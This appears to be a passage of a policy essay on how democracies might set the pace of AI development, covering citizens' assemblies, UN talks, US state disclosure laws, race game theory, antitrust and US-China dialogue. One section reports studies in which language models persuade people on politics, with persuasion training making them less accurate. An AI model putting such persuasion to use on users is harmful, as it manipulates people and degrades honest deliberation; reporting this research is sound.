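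Landemore had set out a separate and faster plan in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three stages:

1. AI chatbots with hundreds of millions of users ask people what they want AI to do and what nobody should ever allow it to do. This could produce a draft statement of principles within months, with separate results for each region.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
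3. Countries hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly then ratifies, changes or replaces the text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

The result would bind governments about as much as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it. Landemore expects that countries refusing to take part would lose access to joint safety research and chip deals. She concedes that many countries violate the Universal Declaration every day.

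A global assembly's most awkward problem is its membership. If 100 people represented the world in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. An American president who wants to win the AI race could easily justify ignoring the assembly. The Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their government's plans, and the American members might doubt what they said. Organisers could give more seats to the countries that build frontier AI, but the assembly would then no longer represent humanity equally.

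Independence from companies is also hard to achieve because the companies hold most of the evidence. An assembly with its own budget would still depend on OpenAI or Anthropic to find out what their newest models can do. Landemore's first stage depends on companies even more, because a company with a stake in the answer would run the chatbot that asks the question and summarises the replies. She admits this is a weakness. She also cites an *Economist* investigation which found that AI models often show more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out that AI companies also fund much of the research on such processes. It criticises how heavily that research relies on random selection and deliberation.

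One modest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people met online for eleven weeks to discuss the climate crisis. The organisers picked points on a map at random, weighted by population, and recruited people nearby. The assembly presented its declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, where negotiators had no duty to respond to it. It showed that organisers can recruit a cross-section of the world within a year, but it gives much less reason to think that governments would listen.

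A global assembly, unlike national ones, might still make it easier for rival governments to agree on a limit. If its Chinese and American members agreed on a level of risk that neither country should accept, each country's leaders could adopt that threshold without appearing to give in to the other country. This would help only if the leaders already wanted an agreement.

### A place in the UN talks

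The aim of a less ambitious campaign is for existing talks to take account of what citizens' assemblies decide. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Recurring themes included human rights, children and unequal access to AI. The next dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

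In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organizers of international AI talks to create "docking points", places in the official process where delegates have to hear and consider the results of public deliberation. Davies also wants funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that connect them to the talks, and wants practitioners to share good evidence with them. At the end of July, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign published recommendations for the next dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, a permanent successor to the 2021 experiment. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* described the permanent assembly as starting with climate.

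A docking point would fix part of what went wrong in Glasgow, since delegates would at least have to consider the result. But the dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs and can't limit anyone's training run. The citizens' track could still influence undecided governments, and it would give people in countries without a frontier AI company one of their few ways to be heard.

### What disclosure laws leave out

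Whoever decides the pace needs to know how capable the newest systems are, and three American states have passed laws requiring companies to publish some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

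The audits are the biggest difference between the three. In California and New York, a company mostly describes its own conduct, and a reader can't easily tell whether it follows its framework, as an auditor could. But auditing whether a company kept its promises won't reveal much if it promised little.

Under these laws, the public learns least about models that companies haven't released. In California, developers have to publish a report on a new frontier model when they deploy it. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months, but the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

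Suppose a company finishes training a model in February, uses it for AI research until September and then releases it. State officials might read a summary of its risks in the spring. An assembly that met from May to July would base its advice on the previous model, without knowing that a much stronger one existed. Neither voters nor the assembly would know how much of the company's research the new model was already doing, which most worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

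A legislature could require companies to announce within 30 days that they have a model substantially more capable than anything they have released, without having to explain how it works. Companies would object that an announcement helps competitors, and they would be partly right, but a society can't decide how fast a model is deployed if it learns about the model seven months late. The legislature could also let an assembly's members question embedded evaluators in private, as jurors sometimes hear secret evidence.

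### Persuasion, advertising and AI mediators

AI can also change people's minds while they deliberate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured on a 100-point scale how much they agreed with a position. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

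AI models seem to have less effect on how people vote in the United States than elsewhere. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. Participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk to an AI about politics, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. But the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and most people have thought less about the pace of AI than about Trump, so their views on it are probably easier to change.

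Persuasion can correct mistakes as well as cause them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it using evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Whether a model's persuasion helps or harms therefore depends largely on who chooses its goal. In a debate about slowing AI, the companies that supply the models would have billions of dollars at stake.

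An assembly is better protected from AI-generated ads than a referendum, because its members can ask a witness whether a video is real. Voters in a referendum would see the same kind of ads as they did in the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in those elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, 2026). Some only replaced stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that he never gave. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by the 11th of that month, and that more than 70% didn't disclose it. Nobody has shown that these ads changed an election result.

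The AI industry also pays for ordinary political advertising. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with over $100 million. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly. Legislators who vote to slow down AI now have to expect a well-funded opponent.

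AI may help people deliberate too. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups of British participants. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and showed the group the likely winner. The model then revised the statement in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But members never spoke to each other, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better than Snohomish County's facilitators.

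In the position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) see AI as a way to expand citizens' assemblies beyond the usual limit of 50 to 200 people. AI can translate, group thousands of comments by theme and moderate discussions at little extra cost per person. They warn that its summaries tend to under-represent minority views, which would be a serious fault in a debate about pace if the minority were, for example, the people who would lose their jobs first. They also think that AI shouldn't speed up the deliberation itself, because people need time to understand one another and reconsider. AI could probably save an assembly weeks of preparation, but if the assembly meets over three weekends, its members would still need most of that time.

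## Keeping a slower pace while rivals compete

If an assembly recommended a two-year delay and parliament agreed, companies in other countries could carry on as before. Fear of this may stop a country from choosing a delay that most of its voters want. The fear is more justified for developing more capable systems, where a rival could gain a lasting lead, than for using AI at home.

### Two linked races

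AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment, while the United States and China compete for economic and military power. Landemore and Tang describe the companies' race as nested inside the countries' race. American labs and officials oppose binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win if the United States slowed down, which makes the international race the "best excuse" for the domestic one.

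As long as American companies keep releasing stronger models, Chinese officials can use the same excuse, citing those models as evidence that Washington isn't holding anyone back. American officials can say the same about Chinese open-weight models, which Axios describes as closing the gap.

Landemore and Tang expect that if the global race ends, it will no longer serve as a justification for the domestic one. Anthropic and OpenAI would still want each other's customers, though, and investors would also resist a slowdown. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market and a record third of American wealth depended on expectations about AI.

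### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios calls the AI labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

Landemore and Tang think that both races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so one leaves only for fear that another will leave first.

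The table shows what one side gets in each game, using made-up numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, in either game | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 4 | 4 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 4 |

The games differ only in what a side gains by racing while its rival holds back. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. But a lead that brought lasting dominance might be worth more. President Trump seems to see it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, according to Hendrix. Even a company that takes the danger seriously could reach this view. If its rivals stopped for a year, it could win their customers, and most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people.

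Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) shows that whether it makes sense to race depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. In her model, two players own 10 units each, and building powerful AI costs 1 unit. If only one player builds it, that player takes everything the other has, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. She then adds a chance *p* that building AI destroys everything both players own.

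With this risk, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, and each player gets 0 if both hold back. A player who trusts the other to hold back should therefore build only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player is building anyway, building is better if *p* is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by copying the other. Grace's example uses 50%, which falls in this range.

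Few people think the risk is as high as 45%, but in the model a disaster is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If a disaster were ten times as bad, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%. A leader who put the risk at 2% would then race against a rival who held back, but one who put it at 20% would not. Landemore and Tang are therefore probably right about people who share Amodei's fears and wrong about those who share Trump's confidence. Among several companies, the least worried one could draw all of them into a race.

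Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players who meet repeatedly can sustain an agreement to go slowly if each threatens to race next time if the other side breaks it. This threat is weak against a company that expects whichever lab automates AI research first to win permanently.

### What verification adds

In the stag hunt above, suppose a company thinks its only rival will hold back with probability *q*. Restraint is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 4, so restraint is the better choice if *q* is above 40%.

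Now suppose there are four rivals who decide independently, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races. The probability that all four hold back is *q*⁴, so the company needs to be about 80% confident that each will hold back before it does the same. If it is only 60% confident in each, the chance that all four hold back is 13%. Restraint is then worth 1.3, so the company should race, even though it would have held back if it faced only one of them.

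Inspections could change that. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of companies that are racing and never accuse an honest one. After a clean report, confidence that a rival is holding back rises from 60% to 88%, because 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88. If all four rivals get clean reports, the chance that everybody is holding back is about 61%, and restraint is worth 6.1. Catching only two thirds of the companies that are racing would still be enough.

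Early warning also reduces the harm from misplaced trust. Suppose a company that quickly learns of a rival's cheating can resume racing and end up with a payoff of 3 instead of 0. With one rival and the same 80% detection rate, the company needs only 21% confidence in its rival to hold back, rather than 40%.

If a national law sets the same enforceable limit for all four rivals, the company has to trust one regulator instead of four boards, so 40% confidence is enough again. The law can't bind Chinese companies, but it would leave American ones with fewer rivals to worry about.

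If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone won't work, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 2 by racing. With an 80% chance of detection, a penalty worth more than 2.5 would remove that gain, so an agreement would need fines or a way to cut off a cheating company's chip supply.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries that would cap the size of training runs and limit dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe applications. Verification is key to the plan because the parties don't trust one another. Research is probably harder to check than large training runs, because a better algorithm can fit on a laptop.

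### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American companies that trusted one another could still face antitrust claims for agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The consumers want an injunction and triple damages.

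According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely on press reports and executives' public statements. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

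The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. If a court accepts this argument, other companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

The case's obvious weakness is that plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives who say that AI should slow down may only share an opinion. But if there was an agreement, good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction.

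Companies may not need a waiver for all joint safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks they have more room than the argument about a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop consumers from suing, as these four did.

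A review of this kind would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warnings about security flaws. A promise not to improve products beyond a certain level is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Congress could avoid this difficulty by setting the limit itself, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of a private agreement. Competitors may lawfully lobby together for such a law, and voters could remove the legislators who passed it.

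### The positions of Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor China has committed to slowing down. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

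Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). That is friendlier than Trump's language, but it isn't an offer to slow down.

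On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

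The day before the summit, the US and China still hadn't said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). A channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't let either side check whether the other is training a stronger model. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and didn't sign their first agreement limiting nuclear arsenals until 1972.

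In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Export controls could give the United States some room to slow down alone. If it is eight months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed, China would need 16 months to catch up. But the controls probably also make a joint slowdown harder to agree on, because a Chinese government that can't buy the best chips may suspect that the agreement is meant to keep China in second place.

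Grace questions whether a careful country should race even if its rival does. In another of her models, two sides divide their effort between safety and capabilities. AI built without enough safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work. If the careful side works only on safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, but the rival benefits from half of that safety work.

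With these numbers, the careful side should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace says her models are flawed and their results depend on many uncertain numbers. This result depends heavily on the rival using other people's safety research, so it is a good argument for publishing such research but a weaker one for giving up a lead.

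### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

A country that only wants to slow the adoption of AI needs less cooperation from other countries. If a French hospital waits three years before using an AI system, French patients miss any benefits it would have brought them in that time, but a hospital in Shanghai that adopts it sooner doesn't gain the power to overrule France. The country can wait as long as it is willing to go without the benefits.

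The European Union kept a slower pace than its rivals on genetically modified crops, approving no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. Several member governments refused to approve more until the EU had stricter rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food chain, though no law ordered the halt. The EU passed those rules in 2003, and approvals resumed the following year.

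American farmers estimated that the halt cost them about $300 million a year in maize sales, and in May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization. In 2006, two years after the halt ended, a WTO panel ruled that the EU had broken trade rules by causing "undue delay". The panel didn't decide whether the crops were safe, and it didn't deny the EU's right to require approval before sale. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 but suspended the request.

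Europe therefore got more than five years to write its rules and faced little penalty under trade law. It also kept its ability to choose, and since 2015 each member state has been able to ban growing modified crops on its own territory. Most have used that power. A government that wants to slow AI adoption could reduce its legal risk by publishing its criteria and deciding each application by a deadline, since the panel objected to the delay rather than to the requirement for approval.

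The halt had economic costs beyond the trade dispute. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, blaming a lack of acceptance of the technology in Europe. European farmers still fed their animals imported modified soya, so the EU kept some of the benefits of these crops while avoiding growing most of them. A country that restricted AI in its own offices could similarly buy goods that foreign firms design with AI, though its own firms might lose business to those competitors.

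Slow adoption of AI would probably cost much more. If AI adds 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth, a country that did without it for five and a half years would then produce about 9% less than it otherwise would. It could recover some of that later by adopting better systems and avoiding other countries' mistakes. Retaliation might also be harsher. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Europe would find it much harder to do without American AI chips, which it can't yet replace, than without American maize.

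### Technologies that societies have held back

Grace lists technologies that societies have slowed out of concern about safety or ethics, even though she thinks they had substantial economic value. The list includes genetically modified food, nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. She argues that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing it forward are weaker than most people think. As evidence, she points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939.

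Grace's best example of countries holding back despite rivalry is the genetic modification of people. It might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, and governments didn't need an explicit agreement to hold back. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. Grace thinks that countries with quite different cultures often reach similar views about what is too risky, and that shame and local laws can then achieve much of what a treaty would.

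Past cases show that societies can hold back a technology, but some of those decisions were probably mistakes. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Restraint also varied between countries. France banned fracking in 2011, while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer.

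AI may be harder to hold back than most of these technologies because its benefits come so quickly. A country that modified its children's genes would wait about twenty years for any advantage, whereas a company can sell a better model within weeks and an army can use it soon afterwards. Nuclear weapons are more like AI in this respect. Nine countries have them, far fewer than could have built them, but widespread fear of nuclear war didn't stop those nine.

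It is also hard to say where to stop. A ban on cloning people has a fairly clear boundary, but AI can improve in small steps, and a system that is 1% better than the last one is usually just more useful. If further improvement becomes disastrous at some point, developers may disagree about how close that point is until one of them reaches it.

European governments could block genetically modified crops with little economic loss because few European farmers grew them. But AI already does part of the work in many offices, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after a ban. Governments therefore have a better chance of slowing new systems, which still need scarce chips, than of withdrawing existing ones.
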